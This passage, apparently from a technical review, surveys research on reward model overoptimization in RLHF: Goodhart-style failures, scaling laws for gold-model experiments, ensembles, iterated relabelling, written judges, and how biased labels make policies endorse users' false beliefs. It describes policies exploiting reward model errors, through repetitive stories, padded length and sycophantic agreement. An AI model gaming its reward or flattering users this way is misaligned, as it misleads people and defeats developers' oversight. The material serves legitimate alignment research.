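Gao and colleagues tried to interpret α and β using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification of the ways optimizing a measure can go wrong. Such failures are named after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Their toy model of a proxy reward X + Z, where X is the gold reward and Z is independent noise, illustrates *regressional* Goodhart, in which selecting for a high proxy reward partly selects for lucky noise. With X and Z each measured from its own average, an answer with a proxy reward of c has an expected gold reward of

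c × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The formula is exact when X and Z are both normal. The best prediction of X from X + Z is then a straight line with slope Cov(X, X + Z) / Var(X + Z), and the covariance equals Var(X) because X and Z are independent. The formula also holds approximately when X is normal and the noise is confined to a narrow range, whatever its distribution. If the noise has a quarter of the gold reward's variance, the slope is 0.8, so a gain of 2 in proxy reward raises gold reward by 1.6 on average. Noise accounts for the same share of the proxy gain however hard one optimizes.

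They base their interpretation of α on this. The proxy reward rises roughly linearly with d, and the gold reward would too if β were zero. They take the difference between the two slopes to be the amount of optimization wasted on noise. The noise is in the reward model, since the labels had none.

Noise of this kind can't make the gold reward fall, so the 2022 paper attributes β mostly to *extremal* Goodhart, in which the reward model fails on answers unlike those in its training data. On this reading, β declines with size because larger reward models are more robust on unfamiliar answers, which is the most natural explanation of why size helps.

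I'd treat the link between β and extremal Goodhart as a plausible hypothesis, partly because the 2023 version of the paper leaves out the passage that makes it, while keeping the interpretation of α. That version says only that the fall in gold reward must come from other kinds of Goodhart or from noise that breaks the formula's assumptions. Heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme errors are far more common than in a normal distribution, breaks them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that under heavy-tailed error some policies can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no better than the initial policy, even with a KL penalty. Noise alone could therefore make the gold reward rise and then fall back towards its starting point. If the noise is independent of the gold reward, though, it could not push the gold reward below that point, because selecting for a high sum of the two never favours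 answers that are worse than average. A gold reward below the initial policy's would be better evidence that the reward model's errors depend on the kind of answer.

The split between α and β is also less clean than the formulas suggest. If labellers prefer long answers only because informative answers tend to be long, a reward model that learns to reward length will waste some optimization on it. In the 2022 paper, Gao and colleagues call this *causal* Goodhart and expect it to look just like noise in the data. A commenter on the forum post doubted that the effects could be separated so neatly. The reply from Gao and colleagues' side was that one can separate out noise that meets the formula's assumptions, and that the rest is "a bit blurry". In reinforcement learning, α also isn't a slope, so one can't subtract it from the slope of the proxy reward.

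### Repeated labelling

If β does reflect answers outside the training range, fresh labels should reduce it. The Anthropic researchers had proposed collecting such labels through a method called iterated online RLHF. A developer trains a policy, asks people to compare its answers, trains a new reward model on the old and new comparisons, and repeats. The new comparisons cover high-scoring answers that were rare in the earlier reward model's training data.

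Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning law to estimate how much this would help. Suppose the developer splits a total distance d into k rounds of length d/k. Suppose also that α and β stay the same in every round, and that distances in √KL add up from one round to the next. That second assumption fits the way KL distance grew with the square of the number of steps. Each round then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and k rounds together gain

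R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Repeating the labelling k times adds βd log k to the gold reward. It leaves the α term unchanged, so it recovers none of the reward lost to noise. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5 and a total distance of 4, or 16 nats, the gold reward rises by 1.2 with one round, 2.6 with two and 4.0 with four.

The researchers point out that the formula can't hold for large k. In this example, sixteen rounds would gain 6.8, which is more than the 5.7 that a perfect reward model could achieve at 16 nats if gold rewards are normal. The error comes from the infinite slope at the start of the reinforcement learning curve, which makes the formula greatly overestimate the gain from very short rounds. The same calculation with the best-of-n law gives d(α − βd/k), which never exceeds αd. Both versions imply that relabelling helps, but the size of the benefit depends heavily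 on the shape of the curve at short distances, where the reinforcement learning law is least reliable.

In this calculation the fresh labels come from the gold model and are always right. With human labels, a new round would correct the reward model's predictions of what labellers like in the new answers. If the labellers prefer a persuasive mistake, the new round would train the reward model to reward it.

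### What the gold model leaves out

The gold model is itself a reward model that learned from people, and it copied them imperfectly. Ouyang and colleagues found that the labellers for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When they trained reward models on four-fifths of the labellers, the models predicted those labellers' choices 72% of the time and the other labellers' choices 70% of the time. This accuracy is respectable given how much people disagree, but it leaves plenty of room for mistakes. Gao and colleagues' experiment treats the gold model's mistakes as correct, so a smaller reward model that is right where the gold model is wrong counts as having made an error.

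The experiment may also make larger reward models look better than they are. The gold model and the trained reward models are all GPT-3 networks, so they may make the same mistakes. According to the 2023 version, the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and the underestimate is likely to get worse as a reward model approaches the gold model's size. The largest reward model had half as many parameters as the gold model. Some of the apparent benefit of size could therefore come from larger reward models being more similar to the gold model, although the experiment can't show how much.

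*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* had reported a similar benefit of size a few months earlier, without using a gold model. Anthropic's researchers split their human comparisons into two halves and trained separate reward models on each, in seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They optimized policies against reward models from one half and scored the results with reward models from the other. The two scores agreed early in training, but the second was lower later on, and larger reward models were more robust. The paper cautions that both sets of reward models may fail in the same ways. One reason to expect this is that the labels are shared. If the people who made the comparisons tend to favor confident errors, both halves of the data will contain that tendency, and both reward models will score those errors highly.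 Splitting the data makes it possible to detect what a reward model picked up by chance from its own half, which is again a form of learning error.

In the forum post, leogao wrote that the mismatch between labels and human intent "plausibly contains a majority of the difficulty of outer alignment", the problem of specifying an objective that matches what people want. The experiment's α and β describe how far a policy can safely be optimized against a reward model that copies the labels imperfectly. They give no estimate of how far it can be optimized before the mismatch between labels and intent becomes a problem.

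## Later studies of size, data, ensembles and written judges

Gao and colleagues gave no formula for the effect of data, and their gold model came from the same family as the reward models trained on its labels. Later researchers worked on both gaps and tried to get the benefit of a larger reward model with less compute. Most still used a gold model, so they mainly measured learning error. Their studies used different sources of labels and different standards of truth for scoring the results, which explains some of the conflict between their findings.

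### Size without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the labels directly, still contains a reward model implicitly. Its loss on a pair of answers is

loss = −log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)), where s(y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

This is the usual reward model loss with s in place of the score. An answer's implicit score measures how much more likely the policy has become to give it, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

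In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues studied overoptimization under DPO and related methods. Their 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less than their 1-billion-parameter one, as Canale (2026) reports in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*. Quality still rose and then fell as optimization continued. Because the same network writes the answers and implicitly scores them, the comparison can't show which role benefited from size. In the 2022 experiment, a larger policy made little difference to overoptimization, which suggests that the scoring benefited, though Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes.

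### How the gold reward grows with data

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, proposes the missing formula for data. For M comparisons and a KL distance of at most K, it proves that the average gain in gold reward satisfies

gain ≤ σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Roughly, the gain grows with √min(log M, K), so whichever of data and optimization pressure is scarcer sets the limit.

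The K part is the limit of σ√(2K) that applies even to a perfect reward model. The data part depends on the number of different labelled answers, which is at most 2M for M comparisons. The theory treats the gold rewards of different answers as independent, so the labels carry no information about an unlabelled answer, and choosing one gains nothing on average. A policy can at best choose the highest-reward labelled answer that suits the prompt. On average, at most 2pM labelled answers suit the prompt, and the highest of m draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. Substituting 2pM for m gives the bound, and the extra 1 allows for a policy that falls back on an average answer.

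A developer can come close to this limit. Comparing every pair among √(2M) answers takes at most M comparisons and is enough to rank them all. The policy can then choose the best of about √(2M) answers instead of 2M. Taking a square root halves a logarithm, so for large M the gain falls short of the bound by a factor of at most about √2. If the labels are randomly noisy, scoring each answer by the share of its comparisons it wins recovers nearly the same order, given enough comparisons.

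The bound also implies that once K exceeds about log(pM), more optimization can't raise the limit. The KL distance of best-of-n is about log n − 1, so a developer who doubles the number of comparisons can roughly double n, which adds only 0.69 nats of KL distance.

The theory bounds the peak gold reward but doesn't explain the decline after it. In the construction that nearly reaches the bound, the policy optimizes the best possible estimate of each answer's reward, so optimizing harder never lowers the average gold reward. The theory also represents only crudely, through p, how real reward models generalize from labelled answers to similar ones.

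The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model from the Llama family and reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from the Qwen3 family. Because the gold and reward models come from different families, shared mistakes are probably less of a problem than in the 2022 experiment. A 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which the researchers paired into 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained the reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, adding whole prompts each time, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest all 1,000. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward that each reward model reached.

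For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the curve a + b√log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for a curve in log M, 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The paper's statistical tests did not distinguish between √log M and log M at this size, although they favoured √log M for the larger reward models with noise-free labels. Both curves imply that the gains from adding data shrink quickly.

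Increasing the dataset 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises √log M by about 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. The gold reward may have risen by more or less than 40%, because the fitted line also has an intercept. Raising √log M by another 40% would take about 60 billion comparisons, and doubling the dataset from 300,000 would raise it by less than 3%. These figures are for a dataset that grows by covering more prompts, and more comparisons on the same prompts might give different returns.

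The fitted curves have the same shape at each reward model size, but the tests don't measure how much a larger reward model raises the peak.

The researchers also drew labels at random, using the probabilities implied by the gold model's scores, which changed 33.6% of them. In tests on the two smaller reward models, the same formula still accounted for 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation. With this kind of noise, the better answer is still more likely to win, so the errors average out over many labels. The experiments included no systematically biased labels or human labels, and the paper lists human preferences as something still to test. The results therefore show only how quickly a reward model approaches the 70-billion-parameter model's judgement.

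### Ensembles of reward models

Large language models are expensive to pretrain, so in 2023 several research groups tried training multiple reward models, called an ensemble, and combining their scores. They hoped the models would make different mistakes, so that an answer that exploited one model's mistake would score poorly with the others.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) repeated the 2022 design with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, first posted in 2023. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, and their trained reward models had 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They also made a version of the training data with 25% of the labels wrong, to imitate disagreement among human labellers. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data, with the models differing only in the random starting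 values of their output layers and the order of their training examples.

The researchers combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose five reward models give answer A the scores 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.8, and answer B the scores 3.0, 0.5, 0.4, 1.0 and 0.6. B has the higher mean, 1.1 to 1.0, because one model rates it very highly. A has the higher minimum, 0.8 to 0.4, and also scores higher when half the variance is subtracted from the mean, 0.99 to 0.63. These two conservative rules guard against an answer that only one model rates highly.

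With best-of-n, the conservative rules showed no overoptimization up to n = 12,500. All three rules beat the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones, but the mean rule still overoptimized when the labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization and needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, and performance suffered. Larger reward models and more data also improved the final gold reward, and ensembles improved it further at each size. Even at 1.3 billion parameters, about the size of the policy, the conservative rules beat a single reward model.

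Later in 2023, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google reached a less favourable conclusion using human labels in *Helping or Herding*. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), using different random starting values and a different sample of web text each time. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each of these language models, giving 25 per size. Two of the tasks used human comparisons, one of Reddit summaries and the other of an assistant's replies.

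For each task and size, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out human comparisons. Increasing the size raised their average accuracy from 65.8% to 71.4% on summaries and from 66.7% to 69.2% on assistant replies. But at every size, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Each reward model also rated the answers it selected well above how models from other pretraining runs rated them. This gap did not disappear at larger sizes, so greater size did not remove the errors that optimization exploits.

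Ensembles helped, and they helped more when the members came from different pretraining runs. On summaries, best-of-n with the largest reward models beat the initial policy's answer 90% of the time with such an ensemble, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run, and 85.3% with the average single model.

These figures depend on which model judges the answers. The judge was a larger T5 model trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models, and the researchers suspected that it shared some of those models' errors. They therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those comparisons, to choose the better answer. Ensembles still did better when PaLM 2 was the judge, but there was more overoptimization under reinforcement learning, with win rates falling as the policy moved further from its starting point. An evaluator trained on the same labels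 as the reward models can therefore underestimate overoptimization.

### Errors that all members share

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for mistakes that ensembles didn't prevent. After reinforcement learning on the assistant task, about half of the answers were lists under the ensemble, as they were under three of the five individual reward models. In the human comparisons, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. The summaries doubled in length, although the labellers' preferred summaries had been only slightly longer than the rejected ones. On the third task, which rewarded factual consistency with a source text, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, and every member of the ensemble rewarded this.

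To see why an ensemble catches some errors and misses others, write the score that member i gives to an answer as

score = intended reward + label error + shared learning error + own learning error of member i

Subtracting one member's score from another's removes the first three terms, because they are the same for both. Disagreement among members therefore measures only their individual learning errors. If labellers favour a persuasive mistake, every member learns to score it highly, so disagreement doesn't reveal it. Averaging the members' scores doesn't remove the mistake either, because it shrinks only the individual errors.

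In the earlier worked example, where labellers reward unearned confidence, best-of-100 against a single reward model with noise of variance 1 gains 0.84 in intended reward under the mild bias. Averaging five reward models with independent noise cuts the noise variance to 0.2 and raises the gain to 1.04, close to the 1.12 that a noise-free copy of the labels would achieve. Under the strong bias, the same averaging increases the loss from 1.45 to 1.69. The five scores differ from one another by the same amount in both cases, so a developer can't tell from their spread whether the bias is mild or strong.

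Coste and colleagues' results fit this account. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, the variance among their reward models started much higher, and it grew by a factor of about 2.5 during reinforcement learning against the mean score. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from that score held the growth to about 20%. The wrong labels simulated disagreement among labellers, which an ensemble can detect because its members settle on somewhat different scores.

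The list-style answers show that ensemble members can also agree because they share a learning error. The labels gave no reason to favour lists, so label bias is an unlikely explanation. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models all extrapolated in the same wrong way to answers far from their training data. Both causes probably contributed to the longer summaries. Labellers slightly preferred longer summaries, and the reward models extended that preference to lengths the labellers had rarely or never seen. Disagreement among members is therefore good evidence of a learning error, but agreement does not show that the score is right.

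An ensemble whose members learned from different groups of labellers could reveal label errors that the groups don't share. Most later work has instead looked for ensembles that need less compute. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a reward model made of merged specialists, reviews several of these methods. One uses a single network with several output layers. Another trains several small add-ons to a shared network, which proved more effective against reward hacking than separate output layers. A third averages the parameters of several reward models into one, so that only one model has to run. The add-on and parameter-averaging methods start from a single pretrained model, as did the less diverse ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues.

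### Repeated retraining

Gao and colleagues had only estimated how much it would help to keep collecting fresh labels on the optimized policy's answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used the same 7-billion-parameter gold model as Coste and colleagues, a 410-million-parameter policy, and reward models built from language models of 70 and 160 million parameters. In each of four rounds, the gold model compared pairs of the current policy's answers to 1,000 prompts, then the researchers trained a new reward model and optimized the policy again. They ran almost every configuration with eight random seeds.

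Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round as the reward models came closer to the gold model. For most methods the improvement slowed after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after four in every design. The gains also slow in Gao and colleagues' formula, where the benefit of k rounds is proportional to log k, which rises by 0.69 in the second round and 0.29 in the fourth.

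Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far gave much higher gold rewards than the alternatives, probably because the older comparisons keep the reward model accurate on ordinary answers. Restarting each round from the initial policy was reliable but limited how far optimization could go. Runs that started elsewhere, such as from the previous round's policy, often failed to recover from overoptimization in an early round.

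As in Gao and colleagues' calculation, all the fresh labels came from the gold model and were right by definition.

### Judges that write their verdicts

The reward models described so far give each answer a score. A generative reward model is a language model that reads two answers and writes which one is better, sometimes after a long passage of reasoning. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, a preprint from October 2026, tested how well such judges train a policy to write stories. Several steps separate what readers enjoy from what the policy learned:

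- **Votes.** Reddit users voted on stories written for the same prompt. The dataset counts the story with more votes as preferred, after filtering by vote margin, engagement, posting time and length. Nobody had to compare the two stories side by side.
- **Gold model.** The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 of these pairs. On 1,000 held-out pairs it agreed with the votes 79% of the time.
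- **Judges.** The gold model relabelled other pairs of human-written stories, and the researchers trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on its labels.
- **Policy.** The judges compared pairs of stories by the current policy, and the researchers trained the policy on their verdicts with DPO, drawing new pairs as the policy changed.

A larger judge can copy the gold model more closely, but it can't make votes reflect taste better or bring the gold model closer to the votes. If a judge agreed with the gold model 83% of the time and the two models' mistakes were independent, the judge would agree with the votes only about 69% of the time, though overlapping errors would change that figure. The researchers measured success by the gold model's preferences, so their findings concern how closely a policy follows that model.

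By this standard, larger judges trained better policies. The researchers rated each policy at different stages of training on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 of winning a comparison. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judges that gave only a verdict, the average of a run's five best ratings was 1,467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,513 with 8 billion and 1,630 with 14 billion. The gap between the first and last corresponds to the higher-rated policy winning about 72% of comparisons. Enlarging the judge therefore still helped when it was already larger than the policy. Size also helped among judges that reasoned before answering, but less regularly, and the 8-billion judge did slightly better than the 14-billion one (1,488 to 1,437).

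A line fitted to the runs gives about 136 points per doubling in size for an answer-only judge and 116 for a reasoning judge. The fit covers 16 configurations with one run each and hasn't been tested on new data, so it may not hold beyond these runs.

### Accurate judges can be poor trainers

At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the answer-only judges did on held-out pairs of human-written stories. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's agreement from 60.0% to 83.2%. But policies trained with the answer-only judges were usually better, reaching a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. The table gives the five comparisons with a 4-billion-parameter policy.

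| Judge size (parameters) | Lead of the answer-only judge's policy at its peak (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |

The intervals come from resampling the recorded comparisons, so they don't include variation between training runs. The reasoning judge won in only one case, which used the smallest policy (0.6 billion parameters).

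Within a single training run, a judge's accuracy was also a poor guide to the quality of the policy it trained. The researchers saved the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several stages and trained a policy with each version. The version saved after 250 steps (79.2% accuracy) produced a better policy than the one saved after 300 steps (82.3%). In another run, the gold rating of a policy trained with a reasoning judge fell from 803 to 501, while its rating by that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972.

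Judges with the same accuracy can make very different mistakes. Suppose judge A gives the wrong verdict on 20% of pairs, scattered at random, while judge B is wrong on only 10%, but always because it prefers a worse story that opens with a dream. A policy trained by A still moves towards better stories, though more slowly than it would with perfect verdicts, while a policy trained by B learns to open its stories with dreams. Test accuracy is also measured on human-written stories, and the policy's own stories become less like those as training proceeds. In DPO, the damage from a wrong verdict also depends on how that particular pair would change the policy's parameters. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation, but they lack the data to measure it.

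The reversal may have other causes. The researchers trained the answer-only judges on correct verdicts and the reasoning judges with reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The gold model is also an answer-only judge from the same Qwen3 family. It may share preferences from pretraining with the other answer-only judges, which would raise the scores it gives to policies trained with them. In a small check with a different, 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, the answer-only side won 42 of 80 comparisons. The interval for its win rate was 42% to 63%, which is compatible with no difference.

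The stories give another reason to be cautious about the gold ratings. When the policy and the answer-only judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated stage opened with the same line. The gold model compared two stories for the same prompt at a time, so it gave no credit for variety across prompts, but someone reading a dozen of the stories in a row would probably object to the repetition.

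## Why a perfectly trained reward model reproduces biased labels

A short mathematical argument can show what happens when the labels themselves are wrong, which gold-model experiments can't. It assumes that the developer has unlimited labels from one unchanging process, that the reward model can represent any scoring function, and that the training loss depends only on the labels. Under these assumptions, the reward model fully reproduces any bias in the labels, and adding parameters or data can't reduce it.

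### From the loss to the log odds

Suppose a user states a false belief. Answer A agrees with it, answer B corrects it, and a share p of labellers chooses A. If the reward model gives A a lead of Δ over B, its average loss on unlimited labels for this pair is

loss = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(Δ))

As before, the loss is lowest when the lead equals the log odds of the labellers' choice, because the slope of the curve, σ(Δ) − p, is zero only where σ(Δ) = p. Solving for the lead gives

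Δ = log(p / (1 − p))

*Mind the Gap* (2026), a theoretical paper on preference learning, describes this result as standard.

The derivation does not use the intended reward. A loss is strictly proper if, as Gans defines it, the only way to minimize it is to report the true probability. For a reward model, that is the probability that a labeller picks A, whether or not A is the better response.

If labellers pick the agreeable but false answer 60% of the time, a perfectly trained reward model scores that answer log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, higher than the correct one, and its average loss is 0.673. A reward model that put the correct answer ahead by the same margin would have a loss of 0.754, higher than the 0.693 it would get by scoring both answers equally. Training therefore pushes a model that starts with the right ranking towards the wrong one.

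More labels make the estimated lead more precise but don't remove its bias. The standard error is about 0.2 with 100 labels and 0.002 with a million, and in both cases the estimates centre on 0.405.

### How optimization amplifies the lead

A lead of 0.405 is small, but optimization can turn it into a large change in behaviour. Shapira and colleagues analyse the policy that maximizes the proxy reward minus a KL penalty. Let t be the tilt strength, which is one divided by the penalty strength β, so a weaker penalty means a larger t. The best policy is then

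π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(t·r(x, y)) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, call this policy π* and rewrite the objective as (1/t) log Z minus (1/t) times the KL distance from π* to the candidate policy. The first term is the same for every candidate, and the second is zero only when the candidate is π*.

Each answer's probability changes by a factor of e^(t·r) before rescaling, so the odds of A against B grow by a factor of e^(0.405t), or 1.5^t. The table shows how often the policy gives the agreeable answer, given how often the initial policy did.

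| Tilt strength t | Initial policy agrees 50% of the time | 10% of the time | 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 69% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 88% | 46% | 7% |
| 10 | 98% | 86% | 37% |

If the policy starts at 50–50, a tilt strength of 1 reproduces the labellers' 60–40 split. At a tilt strength of 10, the policy endorses the false belief 98% of the time. Coste and colleagues' ensemble experiments used KL penalties of 0.2 and 0.01, which correspond to tilt strengths of 5 and 100, although the effect also depends on the scale of the scores and on whether training converges.

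Shapira and colleagues' first theorem gives the change for any property g of the answers, such as agreement with a false belief:

average after optimization − average before = Cov(g, e^(t·r)) / Z

The covariance is over answers from the initial policy, as in Shapira and colleagues' best-of-n formula. For a yes-or-no property, the change is proportional to the share of answers that have the property times the share that don't. They conclude that amplification effectively disappears when the initial policy is confident in its own knowledge, because one of those shares is then close to zero. The last column of the table supports this only for mild optimization. At a tilt strength of 10, a policy that initially endorsed the belief 1% of the time endorses it 37% of the time.

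### Which label biases become reward biases

Labellers may like some agreeing answers to a prompt and dislike others. Shapira and colleagues therefore define B as the log odds that labellers prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, averaged over the initial policy's answers. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the labellers correctly, then under the population-optimal reward, the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers is exactly B. The proof applies the log-odds result to each pair and averages.

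Average log odds can favour one kind of answer even when labellers choose the other more often. Suppose labellers choose nine in ten agreeing answers over any correction 60% of the time, but the remaining tenth are so crude that labellers choose them only 2% of the time. Overall, labellers still choose the agreeing answer 54% of the time. Yet the average log odds, B, is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 3.89, or about −0.02, because the log odds for the crude answers are so strongly negative.

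B determines the direction of change only when optimization is weak. In this example, a very weak tilt slightly reduces agreement. Above a tilt strength of about 0.03, the policy drops the crude answers in favour of the plausible ones, so agreement rises. At a tilt strength of 10, agreement has risen from 50% to 98%, almost what it would be without the crude answers.

Strong optimization can also make a policy more accurate. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which agreeing answers score higher on average but a few corrections score highest. If every agreeing answer scores 1, while one correction in ten scores 3 and the rest score 0, the policy agrees more often than the initial policy at tilt strengths below about 0.9 and less often above that. At a strength of 5, it almost never agrees. Labels that are biased on average can therefore produce an accurate policy, provided that labellers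 strongly prefer the best corrections and the initial policy sometimes writes them.

The bias may come from labellers who find agreement supportive or polite, or who share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this, and predict that independent labellers would produce a less agreeable reward model.

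They also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops optimization from increasing agreement, which is a penalty on agreeing answers. In the simple case where every agreeing answer leads by 0.405 in reward, the penalty is 0.405 at any tilt strength. Applying it requires detecting agreement and knowing which of the users' beliefs are false. No number of biased labels can provide that knowledge.

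### Random noise behaves differently

Suppose labellers prefer the correct answer 90% of the time, but an unreliable interface flips 30% of the labels at random. The correct answer then wins 66% of the recorded choices (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). Its lead in the population-optimal reward drops from 2.20 to 0.66, but it still has the higher reward.

Flipping a share f of the labels multiplies the distance between the preference rate and one half by 1 − 2f. If f is below one half, the answers keep the same order, but with 30% of labels flipped, it takes about six times as many labels to tell which of two close answers is preferred. Once the developer has enough labels, a weaker KL penalty can make up for much of the preferred answer's smaller lead.

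*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) models the value a labeller perceives in an answer as the answer's average value plus random noise. It proves that if the noise has the same distribution for every answer, unlimited comparisons are enough to rank the answers by average value. The noise must also meet a mild technical condition, which normal and uniform distributions satisfy. The theorem doesn't cover noise that is larger for some kinds of answer, such as long technical ones that are hard to check.

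Ball's claim that labellers' disagreement sets a ceiling that more data can't lift therefore fails for random noise.

Pooling annotators' votes strengthens whatever they tend to choose, whether right or wrong. Ball's baseline in the CAPE experiments, a preference-trained model, learned from the majority vote of five annotators on each comparison. If each annotator independently picks the right answer 66% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. If each picks the wrong answer 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 68% of the time, and the wrong answer's lead in the reward grows from 0.405 to 0.77.

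Ball's supporting evidence is also weaker than it looks. Ball cites Gao and colleagues' experiment as evidence that reward models learn annotators' biases and inconsistencies, but a gold model labelled the data in that experiment without noise. Ball also says that disagreement stays constant even with detailed guidelines, but the paper's own annotators agreed much more often when the question named specific criteria.

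Ball argues more convincingly that two annotators who disagree are often both right by their own values. Differences in values don't average out as noise does, and a reward model that gives each answer one score has to combine them somehow.

### Preferences that no single score can fit

The log-odds result covers one pair of answers at a time. To match every pair at once, a reward model needs the log odds to be additive: if they are 1 for A over B and 1 for B over C, they must be 2 for A over C. Real preferences need not follow this pattern, and when they don't, a reward model of any size will fail to match them because it gives each answer a single number.

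The extreme case is a cycle, where 70% of labellers prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. *Mind the Gap* notes that no single score per answer can represent this. If the data contains all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting reward model scores the answers equally and predicts 50% for every pair, which is wrong by 20 percentage points each time. If nobody compares A with C, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly but predicts that 84% of labellers would choose A over C, when 70% would choose C.

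*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves a general result that covers this case. Bradley–Terry training finds the scores whose predicted choice rates are closest to the labellers' actual rates, measured by KL divergence and averaged over the pairs in the data. It recovers the actual rates only if they fit the Bradley–Terry form. Otherwise the scores depend on which pairs the developer chose to compare as well as on what people prefer.

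In their experiment on artificial data with 16 items, some prediction error remained after the learning error had shrunk. They trained small networks on preferences that fit the form and on preferences altered to break it without changing the best-fitting scores. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the average error in predicted choice rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the preferences that fit. For the altered preferences, it fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points, even though the learned scores came at least as close to the best-fitting ones.

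Shapira and colleagues' lower bound on the average lead of agreeing answers is B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where this misfit is the part of ε that extra parameters can't remove.

The misfit can even reverse the direction of a bias. Shapira and colleagues give an example with two agreeing and two correcting answers. Labellers prefer the correcting answer in three of the four mixed pairs, but in the fourth they choose the agreeing one 98% of the time, which makes B positive (0.32). The best-fitting scores still rate the agreeing answers slightly lower on average, by 0.07. Those scores miss the labellers' choice rates on mixed pairs by about 17 percentage points on average, so the bound holds but isn't useful here.

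### One score for labellers who differ

Differences between labellers are a common reason for the misfit. Siththaranjan and colleagues study "hidden context", which is anything that affects a labeller's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity, mood, income or instructions.

A reward model trained on unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average win rate, the average probability that labellers prefer it to another answer. At the minimum of the training loss, the slope is zero, which requires the average win rate that the model predicts for each answer to equal the answer's actual average win rate. A higher reward score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores put the answers in the same order as their actual win rates.

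Win rates don't measure how much each labeller cares. The paper's example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly from high-income families. Most prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of labellers have high incomes and lose 1 from the slight annoyance of seeing the information, while the other 20% gain 10 from it. Including it gains 1.2 on average, but the reward model learns to score answers that leave it out higher by log 4, or about 1.4. If the information were worth only 1 to the low-income students, leaving it out would be better on average, but the labels would be the same.

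Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns from comparisons alone can always rank options correctly by their average value, even with unlimited data. They add that average value isn't necessarily the right target, since it could let a small group with extreme preferences dominate.

A small artificial experiment shows how far a ranking by Borda count can differ from a ranking by average value. Options ranged from 0 to 1. Those below 0.8 were worth their own number to everyone, while each option above 0.8 was worth twice its number to half the labellers and nothing to the rest, so every option's average value was its own number. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, under which the option at 1.0, the best on average, ties with the option at 0.45, and the options just below 0.8 rank highest.

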